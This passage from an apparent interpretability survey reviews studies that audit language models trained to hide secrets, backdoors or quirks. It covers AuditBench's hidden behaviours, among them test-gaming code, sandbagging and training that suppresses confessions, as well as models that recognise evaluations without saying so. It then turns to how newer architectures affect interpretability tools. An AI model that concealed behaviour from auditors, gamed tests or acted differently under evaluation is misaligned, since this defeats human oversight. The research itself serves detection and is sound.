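A feature with an average activation of 4 that is active on 10% of ordinary text scores 9.2. One with an average activation of 2 that is active on 0.1% scores 13.8, so it ranks higher.

The most successful outside methods relied on the model's tendency to continue any text. With prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model completes it. With user persona sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's next message, because the model's training to keep secrets may apply only to its replies as an assistant.

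On ordinary requests, the internal readings improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. Readings from the original model, before it learned the secret, did not help, except slightly with the encoded instructions, which that model could already partly decode. The useful information therefore came mostly from the training.

When the auditor asked about the secret directly, prefilling and user persona sampling did best, with success rates above 90% for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Internal readings also helped in these two settings, but less. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so there may be nothing to read at that moment. No method did well on the secret word, apparently because training had strongly suppressed that one English word. Prefilling worked notably better when the researchers asked for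 the word in another language.

The auditor had a lot of help because it knew what kind of secret to look for. For gender, it only had to choose between two options, so it would be right half the time by guessing. A list of words from a lens is much easier to use if the auditor already knows that one of them may be the secret.

### Fourteen hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *AuditBench*. Their auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, had to identify a hidden behaviour without knowing what kind it was. The agent could chat with the model and use one additional tool before making ten predictions. An audit succeeded if any prediction was right.

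The 14 behaviours included flattering every user and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, two on example conversations and two on invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained one model in each pair on conversations in which it didn't confess to the behaviour, while the other's training also penalised confessions. The agent audited each of the 56 models 16 times with each tool.

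| What the agent could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and user persona sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three tools without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools worked only when another language model wrote many varied prompts for them. Without those prompts, the agent never used the raw-text tool in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

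The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal vectors, were among the better internal tools. On models trained on documents without the penalty for confessing, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with the penalty, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points compared with chat alone.

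An extra tool can make an audit worse by distracting the auditing agent. Steering adds a vector to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. Steering towards honesty often made models report faults they didn't have, which the agent then wasted effort investigating.

The comparison may also disadvantage the internal tools. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles analysed activations from 50 generic prompts, whereas the prompts for the outside tools came from a model to which the agent could give hints. A bias that appears only in discussions of particular laws may not show up in the activations from a generic prompt.

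Even so, internal tools helped a lot in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when a user brought up specific legislation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with the raw-text tool and generated prompts. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and no internal tool helped. User persona sampling with generated prompts found this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on the training, because the users the model invented claimed to work at Anthropic.

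The agent also had to interpret the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

However, outside methods aren't always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which auditors without access to the models' internals couldn't identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

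### Whether a model recognises a test

The secrets discussed so far were fixed, but whether a model recognises that it is being tested can change with every prompt. A model that notices a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use, and may not mention the test in its written reasoning. When the UK AI Security Institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. However, it mentioned being in an evaluation without being asked only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

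*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) quotes these figures and describes a way to test detection methods. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to include a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, but not to mention this in its reasoning. They then used probes, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles to predict the sign from earlier activations. They had built all three on the original Qwen model, so none had learned what the sign meant.

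The table gives the AUC on four sets of prompts, measured just before the model began its reasoning. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen response with the sign gets a higher score than a randomly chosen response without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. WildChat contains real conversations with users, BBH contains reasoning problems, and the other two sets contain prompts that hint at an evaluation.

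| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten probes | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Jacobian lens, original word list | 0.676 | 0.542 | 0.519 | 0.446 | 0.531 |
| Jacobian lens, extended word list | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle, best question | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

The Jacobian lens scores add up the probabilities that the lens gives to words about evaluation. The version with the extended list also subtracts a score for words about ordinary deployment, so the longer list may not explain all the improvement from 0.531 to 0.717. Both versions depend on the researcher already suspecting evaluation awareness, since otherwise they wouldn't know which words to count.

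The best results are probably too favourable. The extended lens score was the best of 22 on these same prompts, and Donnelly and colleagues likewise selected the best probe and the best oracle question. BBH is also a poor test, because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the median falls to 0.657 for the extended lens score, 0.562 for the oracle and 0.527 for the probe. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable.

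The section sign is an imperfect label too. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%, and telling it that it wasn't lowered the figure to zero. The sign does depend on the idea of evaluation, but when the model isn't told whether it is being evaluated, it mainly recognises exam-like formats as evaluations. A method that correctly detected suspicion about a user's motives could therefore score badly against this label.

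### How the secret was trained in

In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents without the penalty for confessing, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the penalty. The best outside tools lost almost all their advantage on this harder group, where no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Part of the difference could come from how strongly each model showed its behaviour, which Sheshadri and colleagues didn't equalise.

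In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this difference. They gave models with about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed it about equally often. They then searched for the quirks with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens.

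The results still depended strongly on the training method, and the ranking of the methods changed from one quirk to another. Quirks were fairly consistently hard to find when the researchers had built them into the model's original preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers is better. This is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice than adding a quirk to a finished model.

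Quirks were also harder to find in models that had learned them from another model's answers (distillation). With an activation oracle, an investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in distilled ones. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of the usual training texts leaves traces that make a quirk easier to find, and that distilled models don't pick these up.

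Cywiński and colleagues had a similar problem in an earlier version of their study. The internal methods worked unrealistically well on the secret-word model because its training data contained little besides the secret. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation, but this may not always work. When Szablewski and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated data, the oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four.

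Internal methods generally worked best when Szablewski and colleagues could compare the trained model with the original. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) used such comparisons to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt activates. The researchers subtracted the original weights from the new ones, found the main directions of change, and turned these into words with a refined Jacobian lens. In 11 of 12 settings, the top ten words included one that named the backdoor.

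However, this score requires knowing the right word in advance, whereas an auditor would have to recognise it in the list. On backdoors that nobody had designed to evade detection, comparing the two models' output probabilities worked about as well as any internal method. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. Some apparent detections also appeared in the controls, so they were signs of the additional training rather than a backdoor. Every method failed on at least one backdoor or evasion attempt.

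This suggests that internal methods would be worse at finding real secrets than planted ones. An unwanted behaviour may develop gradually during a long training run, leaving no clean earlier model for comparison. But the evidence that realistic training makes quirks harder to find comes from small models with harmless quirks, and larger models may represent something like deception differently.

### Explaining a closed model through an open one

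Outsiders can't apply internal methods to closed models such as GPT or Claude. Even the best outside tools in AuditBench require an interface that lets the user write part of the model's reply or have the model continue raw text, and an ordinary chat window allows neither. Researchers can study an open model instead, but the explanations they find may not apply to the closed one.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how well explanations carry over between eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main task was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. If a company provides the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", an outsider can subtract the second from the first to get the logit difference. The researchers removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change in this difference as that sentence's attribution.

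The measure of agreement between two models was $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's scores that a straight-line fit to the other model's scores explains.

| What they compared on BoolQ | Median $r^2$, all pairs | Median $r^2$, open with closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.718 | 0.669 |
| Attributions to sentences | 0.451 | 0.404 |

An open model's attributions therefore typically explain about 40% of the variation in a closed model's. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, the median across all pairs fell to 0.168.

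The higher agreement on predictions is partly misleading. Two models that usually answer correctly will both give positive scores when the answer is yes and negative scores when it is no, which raises $r^2$ even if their confidence on individual questions is unrelated. When the answer was yes, $r^2$ was 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions; when it was no, the values were 0.407 and 0.429.

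Average attention to each sentence explained only about 0.2% of the variation in attributions, although it was very similar across the open models (median $r^2$ of 0.904). Removing a sentence also changed the final vector by a similar amount in different open models (0.843), but how closely that change aligned with the direction that raises "yes" over "no" varied much more between models (0.201).

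An open model can still be useful for some questions. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open substitute for GPT-4o. On the one-third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple method based on shared words and 29% for chance. On the other questions, it did so 47% of the time. Researchers can measure this support using Qwen alone, so they can tell in advance when its explanation is more likely to apply to GPT-4o.

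Chlenski and colleagues tested only tasks with a fixed set of answers. They had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because these don't provide log-probabilities. A substitute model is also unlikely to reveal a secret that training gave to only one model. In the trials by Cywiński and colleagues, internal readings from the original model hardly helped the auditor, even though the secret-keeping model differed from it only by additional training.

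## What happens when the architecture changes

GPT and Qwen models recall facts differently, which shows that an explanation of one model can fail for another with the same basic design. Changing the design may also remove the values a method needs for its calculations. Model builders have altered almost every part of the Transformer since GPT-2, mostly to save memory and computation on long texts.

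### Rotary positions

Vaswani and colleagues added a position pattern to each embedding. Llama 3, Qwen3 and most other recent open models instead rotate every query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. This method, called rotary position embedding, divides the $d_k$ entries of a query or key into pairs and turns each pair at its own speed. As *AdaRoPE* (2026) explains, the attention score then depends only on the distance between the two tokens. With vectors as rows, the score is:

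$$s_{ij}=\frac{(x_iW_Q)\,R_{j-i}\,(x_jW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Elhage and colleagues could turn a head's query-key matrix into a table of which tokens attend to which, because the same matrix applied to every pair of tokens, whatever the distance between them. With rotary position embeddings, the matrix is $W_QR_{j-i}W_K^\top$, which depends on the distance $j-i$, so each distance needs its own table.

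The repair is to separate the speeds. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) writes the unscaled score as a sum over the pairs of entries $f$, where $\Delta=i-j$ is the distance and $\theta_f$ the speed:

$$s_{ij}\sqrt{d_k}=\sum_f\left[a_f\cos(\theta_f\Delta)+b_f\sin(\theta_f\Delta)\right]$$

The coefficients $a_f$ and $b_f$ depend on the two tokens' vectors but not on the distance between them, so a researcher can compute them from two fixed matrices per speed. Suppose a query and a key match perfectly in one pair, so that $a_f=1$ and $b_f=0$. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token, so its contribution falls from 1 at distance 0 to −0.99 at distance 3. In a head with 128 entries and the usual settings, the slowest pair turns by less than 7 degrees over 1,000 tokens and still contributes 0.99. A researcher who wants to know what content a head attends to far back in a text can therefore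 start with the slow pairs. *Full Attention Strikes Back* uses these pairs to select distant tokens with little computation.

Rotary position embeddings also give some meaning to the individual coordinates of queries and keys, which otherwise have none. The embeddings rotate coordinates in pairs, and mixing two pairs that rotate at different speeds would change what the model computes, so a researcher can study each pair separately.

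The output-value matrix is unaffected, because the model rotates only queries and keys. Transformed values, term lengths and direct logit attribution work as before.

### Shared and compressed keys

In Llama 3 8B, each layer has 32 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and value vectors, so four heads share each set. This arrangement, grouped-query attention, reduces the memory that the model needs for earlier tokens. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) numbers the query heads $h$ and the shared groups $g$ separately. In that notation, every head still has its own pair of matrices:

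$$W_{QK}^{h}=W_Q^{h}\left(W_K^{g}\right)^{\top},\qquad W_{OV}^{h}=W_V^{g}\,W_O^{h}$$

The rotation goes between $W_Q^h$ and $W_K^g$ as before. A researcher can no longer patch one head's key or value vector separately, since this changes the other three heads in the group too. Patching the head's query or output avoids the problem. Value Zeroing already removes a token's value vector from every head in the layer, so sharing doesn't affect it.

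DeepSeek-V3 uses latent attention, which compresses each token's vector into a much shorter one, $c_j=x_jW_{\text{down}}$. Every head then computes its value vectors and most of its keys from $c_j$. The output-value matrix gains one more factor:

$$W_{OV}^{h}=W_{\text{down}}\,W_V^{h}\,W_O^{h}$$

The model also normalises $c_j$, so an analyst has to hold another scale fixed. But the compression creates a useful place to intervene, because anything the layer's heads copy from a token has to pass through the 512 dimensions of $c_j$, compared with 7,168 in DeepSeek-V3's residual stream. DeepSeek-V3 also rotates only a separate part of each query and key, so the unrotated part still has a single query-key matrix for all distances.

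### Gates and learned sinks

Su and colleagues describe several changes that let a head do nothing without using an attention sink. One is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the target token and multiplies by the head's output:

$$\text{Attn}_i=g_i\sum_ja_{ij}\,x_jW_VW_O$$

Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 have gates of this kind, but theirs scale each entry of the head's output separately before $W_O$. The output is still a sum over source tokens, but the attention weight alone is even less informative. If a head gives "France" a weight of 0.8 and the gate is 0.02, the effective weight is 0.016. Calculations of term lengths and direct logit attribution therefore need to include the gate as a factor. Gates also make it easier to tell when a head is idle, which researchers otherwise have to infer from the weight on the first token.

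OpenAI's gpt-oss models instead add a learned number $b$ to the softmax of each head:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_ke^{s_{ik}}}$$

The extra term takes up attention but has no value vector. If $b$ is 2 and three tokens all have a score of 0, each token gets a weight of 0.10, and the remaining 0.71 adds nothing to the head's output. Splitting that output by source token is still exact. However, rollout assumes that each row of weights adds up to 1, so it would lose credit at every layer unless the analyst rescales the rows.

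Su and colleagues report that gates improve performance and reduce the damage from storing a model at lower precision. Model builders didn't adopt gates to help interpretability.

### Attention weights that nobody stores

Even an unmodified Transformer may not provide attention weights, because most software now computes attention with fused kernels such as FlashAttention. These kernels process the tokens in blocks and combine the results without storing the full matrix of weights. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, notes that the output is mathematically identical to that of ordinary attention, while memory use grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

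The model computes the same thing as before, but a researcher can no longer read the attention weights out of a normal run. It is usually better to save the queries and keys and recompute only the weights the analysis needs than to switch to slower software that stores them all. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, storing all the attention weights for a 10,000-token prompt would take about 200 GB at 16 bits per number, compared with about 20 MB for just the weights from the last token to all earlier ones.

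That is enough to split a head's credit among source tokens, or to run AT2, which needs only the attention weights from the answer tokens. Rollout needs every row of attention weights in every layer. Chefer's method also needs the gradient for every attention weight, which fused kernels don't return. Value Zeroing, head ablation and gradients with respect to the embeddings all work with fused kernels, because they need only the kernel's inputs and outputs or the ordinary backward pass.

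### Mixture-of-experts layers

Many large models replace each feed-forward layer with a set of smaller ones, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token and adds their outputs, weighted by $r_e$:

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{chosen}}r_e(x)\,\text{FFN}_e(x)$$

Mixtral has 8 experts per layer and DeepSeek-V3 has 256. A layer's output is still a sum, and every neuron still has a fixed output vector, so direct logit attribution needs only the router's weight as an extra factor. AttnLRP's good results on Mixtral show that relevance propagation can work with experts.

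Interventions are harder to interpret in mixture-of-experts models. Barez and colleagues point out that patching an activation can change which experts are used in later layers, so the measured effect includes both the patched information and the change of experts. Repeating the experiment with the original routing held fixed separates the two. If a patch lowers a logit by 2.0 normally and by 0.5 with fixed routing, the other 1.5 came from the change of experts. Attribution patching would miss most of that 1.5, because gradients don't capture a sudden switch from one expert to another.

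The experts also add to the number of places to search for circuits. A router that picks 8 of 256 experts can choose among about 400 trillion combinations in a single layer, and a circuit found on one set of prompts may involve experts that are never active on other prompts.

### Several residual streams

The changes so far leave the residual stream alone. Hyper-connections replace it with several parallel streams that the model mixes at every layer. In the version developed at DeepSeek, the $n$ streams form the rows of a matrix $X_l$:

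$$X_{l+1}=H_{\text{res}}X_l+H_{\text{post}}^{\top}\,F_l\!\left(H_{\text{pre}}X_l\right)$$

$H_{\text{pre}}$ combines the streams into one input for the layer $F_l$, $H_{\text{post}}$ distributes the layer's output among the streams, and $H_{\text{res}}$ mixes the streams' existing contents. The model computes these matrices for each input. A component's output therefore no longer stays in the streams where the component wrote it, and a lens could be applied to any of several vectors at each position.

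Much of the old arithmetic can be recovered, because the entries in each column of $H_{\text{res}}$ add up to 1. Mixing moves content between streams but leaves their total unchanged. Adding up the rows gives:

$$\sum_sX_{l+1,s}=\sum_sX_{l,s}+\Bigl(\sum_sH_{\text{post},s}\Bigr)F_l\!\left(H_{\text{pre}}X_l\right)$$

This is an ordinary residual stream in which each layer's output has one extra scaling factor. If a model adds its streams together before the unembedding, direct logit attribution works on the total. But the total doesn't determine what later layers receive, since each layer combines the streams in its own proportions. Two outputs with the same direct attribution can therefore have very different effects on later layers.

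In *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), Peng, Rai and colleagues trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams to test how the streams differ. Holding the mixing matrices at their original values, they set two streams to zero, restored one, and measured how much of the damage to the output probabilities this repaired. For streams 0 and 2, restoring either one repaired 75% to 81% of the damage, so the two could largely replace each other. For streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 repaired 82%, but restoring stream 1 repaired only 67%. A standard measure of similarity between representations had rated both pairs as alike, so it did not reveal this difference.

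Peng and colleagues could not use the usual test of factual recall, because their model answered only 65 of 21,919 prompts correctly. Their results show that patching and ablation still work with several streams, but they don't show what any stream does.

A related design replaces the running total with attention over the outputs of earlier layers, so each layer's input is a weighted sum of those outputs, with weights that depend on the text. One can still divide the final sum among the components by holding the weights fixed. But no vector persists from layer to layer, so there is less reason to expect a lens built for the last layer to work on earlier ones.

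### Attention matrices from recurrent layers

Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention and state-space layers such as Mamba keep a memory of fixed size instead and update it at each token. In a simple version, the memory is a matrix $S_t$ that fades by a factor $\lambda_t$ at each step:

$$S_t=\lambda_tS_{t-1}+k_t^{\top}v_t,\qquad o_t=q_tS_t$$

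Nothing in this calculation is an attention weight, but substituting each step into the next produces one:

$$o_t=\sum_{j\le t}\left(\lambda_{j+1}\cdots\lambda_t\right)\left(q_tk_j^{\top}\right)v_j$$

The two bracketed factors multiply the value vector $v_j$ just as an attention weight would. If $\lambda$ is always 0.9, a token ten steps back retains 35% of its original strength. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf derived matrices of this kind for Mamba in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024).

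These recovered weights can be negative and needn't add up to 1, so they can't be read as shares of attention. Mamba has a separate matrix for each of thousands of channels in a layer, far more than anyone could inspect as heat maps. It also mixes neighbouring tokens before the memory update, so the weight on one position partly reflects the tokens just before it. Computing every weight takes work quadratic in the sequence length, which the recurrent layer was meant to avoid.

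### Lenses, steering and probes on Mamba and RWKV

Mamba and RWKV are recurrent language models that have a residual stream but no attention layers. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested both models with three tools that need only a residual stream.

The tuned lens worked on Mamba and RWKV much as it does on Transformers. It predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. The logit lens did much worse in Mamba's early layers than in RWKV's. The Mamba models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so in early layers the logit lens mostly returns the input token. A Transformer that shares its matrices could have the same problem.

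Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, compared with 0.2 in a Transformer of similar size trained on the same data. The recurrent models also allowed a new kind of steering, changing the memory instead of the stream. After one such change just before its reply, RWKV told a story in French about a dog. Changing both the memory and the stream had slightly more effect than changing either alone, but less than the sum of the two effects.

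For the third test, Paulo and colleagues trained Mamba to answer questions wrongly whenever the prompt mentioned "Bob". Linear probes trained on prompts that mentioned "Alice" could still find the right answer in the model's activations on the "Bob" prompts, as they could in the Transformer.

The tuned lens depends on the residual stream, and a probe works on any network, so their success on a new architecture is little evidence of whether methods that depend on attention will work there.

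### Lookups in hybrid models

Recent open models often combine the two kinds of layer. Qwen3.5 has three linear-attention layers for every ordinary attention layer, and Granite 4.0 has four attention layers among 40. Nemotron-H and Kimi Linear are also hybrids. The few attention layers provide ordinary attention weights, and they seem well suited to finding facts in the prompt. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) tests the hypothesis that looking up information in the prompt depends only on these layers. If that were true, researchers could study such lookups with standard attention tools and ignore the rest of the model.

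Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found that the linear-attention layers are essential too. They gave the models a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, layer 19 was the first attention layer that could find the answer. They then removed the outputs of one block of linear-attention layers at a time.

| Block removed from Qwen3.5-9B | Correct answers | Layer 19's attention to the right entry |
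|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.83 |
| The first block | 1% | 0.06 |
| The block just before layer 19 | 100% | 0.06 |

The last row is another case of self-repair. When layer 19 stopped finding the right entry, later attention layers compensated, although the model's preference for the right answer fell by half. In two smaller models with less redundancy, removing the corresponding block lowered accuracy to 13% and 0%.

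To see more clearly what the block before layer 19 does, Zeng and colleagues replaced its output at the last position with the output from a prompt that had the same list but a different question. The model then answered the other question in 99% of cases, and layer 19 attended to the corresponding entry. Replacing the output of any other block had no effect. The linear-attention block thus prepares the query, and the attention layer uses it for the lookup. A heat map of layer 19 would correctly show which entry the model used, but not why, because that depends on layers that have no heat map.

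The first block's role in this task was much simpler. Replacing it with a linear map that processes each token separately kept accuracy at 100%. But the replacement made the model far worse at predicting ordinary text, so the block must do more than this task requires.

Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, studied questions that need two lookups. For example, the prompt states that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, and asks where the ball is. They copied the residual stream at the last token into a run on another story, in which Alice is somewhere else. If the copied vector contains "Alice", the model should output her location in the second story. If it already contains the answer, the model should output "garden". By copying at each layer in turn, they could find the layer where the vector changes from containing the name to containing the location.

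In all twelve models that Kale and colleagues tested, the lookup happened mainly at layers with attention. Nemotron-H has only four attention layers, but they accounted for 95% of the change. On a second task with people and places, that share fell to 86% because recurrent layers did some of the lookup. Kale and colleagues confirmed this by writing a different fact into the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer. In some hybrids, this made the new answer 1.3 to 2.7 times as likely relative to the alternative. It had no such effect in three of the seven hybrids, and neither architecture nor training explained the difference. Analyzing attention weights would therefore reveal most of a lookup in these models but could miss part of it, and nobody can yet tell from a model's design whether it will.

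Both studies relied on replacing or removing activations, which works on any network. Input-output methods such as occlusion, SHAP and direct questions need even less adjustment, because they work the same way on a Transformer, a hybrid or a model that only its developer can inspect. Methods that work on any architecture also keep their old weaknesses. For example, in all twelve of Kale and colleagues' models, a linear probe could still find the name "Alice" after the layer that turned it into a place, even in models where the name no longer had any usable effect on the answer.

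### Building models that are easier to read

Some researchers change the architecture to suit interpretability methods, rather than adapting the methods to new architectures. An early attempt, the softmax linear unit, made strongly active neurons in a feed-forward layer suppress the others. Barez and colleagues report that more neurons then each responded to only one concept. But the model also stored many features in the weakly active neurons, and a later normalisation step amplified them.

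*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) splits the residual stream in two. Attention writes only to a token stream, which starts as the embeddings, and feed-forward layers write only to a context stream, which starts at zero. Heads take their value vectors from the token stream but compute queries and keys from both streams. If the attention weights and normalisation are held fixed, an analyst can divide the token stream exactly among the input words, because no feed-forward output enters it. DecompX and DePass need approximations to divide feed-forward outputs among the input words.

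Kerce and Fox also limited how heads exchange information. In the version they recommend, the value and output steps can only scale what one head passes to another, using one number for each pair of heads. With six heads, each step has a table of 36 numbers, which a person can read directly.

| Exchange between heads | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 2.42 | – |
| Single numbers in attention (recommended) | 2.48 | 2.5% |
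| None in attention | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| None in attention or feed-forward layers | 2.62 | 7.9% |

An increase in loss from 2.42 to 2.48 means the model gives the correct token about 6% less probability on average. The full increase for the recommended version is larger, because the unrestricted model in the table already has two streams. In a separate comparison, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67 (about 3.5%). Freezing the token stream at the original embeddings did not raise it further (2.66). With the token stream frozen, an attention weight in any layer refers to the actual word at that position, which solves one of the main problems with heat maps.

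When Kerce and Fox removed the token stream from a trained model, the loss rose by 36%, compared with 9.5% when they removed the context stream. This shows that the model relied more on the token stream, but they didn't test whether researchers could explain the model's answers any better. The models had fewer than 30 million parameters and were trained on school materials, so the effect could be quite different in a large general model.

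OpenAI researchers trained models with sparse weights. As Barez and colleagues describe it, training keeps only the largest entries of each weight matrix after every step and sets the rest to zero, keeping fewer entries as it proceeds. In the sparsest models, fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero. Each neuron then takes input from only a few others, and the circuits for particular tasks are much smaller. Replacing activations with their averages confirmed that these circuits were necessary and sufficient for the tasks.

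Models perform worse as their weights become sparser. Making the model larger eases this trade-off, so a larger sparse model can match a smaller one's performance with simpler circuits. But training takes far more computation than usual, and the researchers had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, thousands of times fewer than the largest open models have.

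Sparse-attention training can start from a model that is already trained. Draye and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with a penalty on the number of tokens each head attends to, while keeping its prediction loss close to the original. Barez and colleagues, in a survey Draye co-wrote, report that performance barely changed, which suggests that many attention connections were unnecessary. The attribution graphs also became easier to analyse because fewer heads carried the influence of one feature to another. However, an explanation of the altered model may not be exactly true of the original, as with removing LayerNorm from GPT-2.
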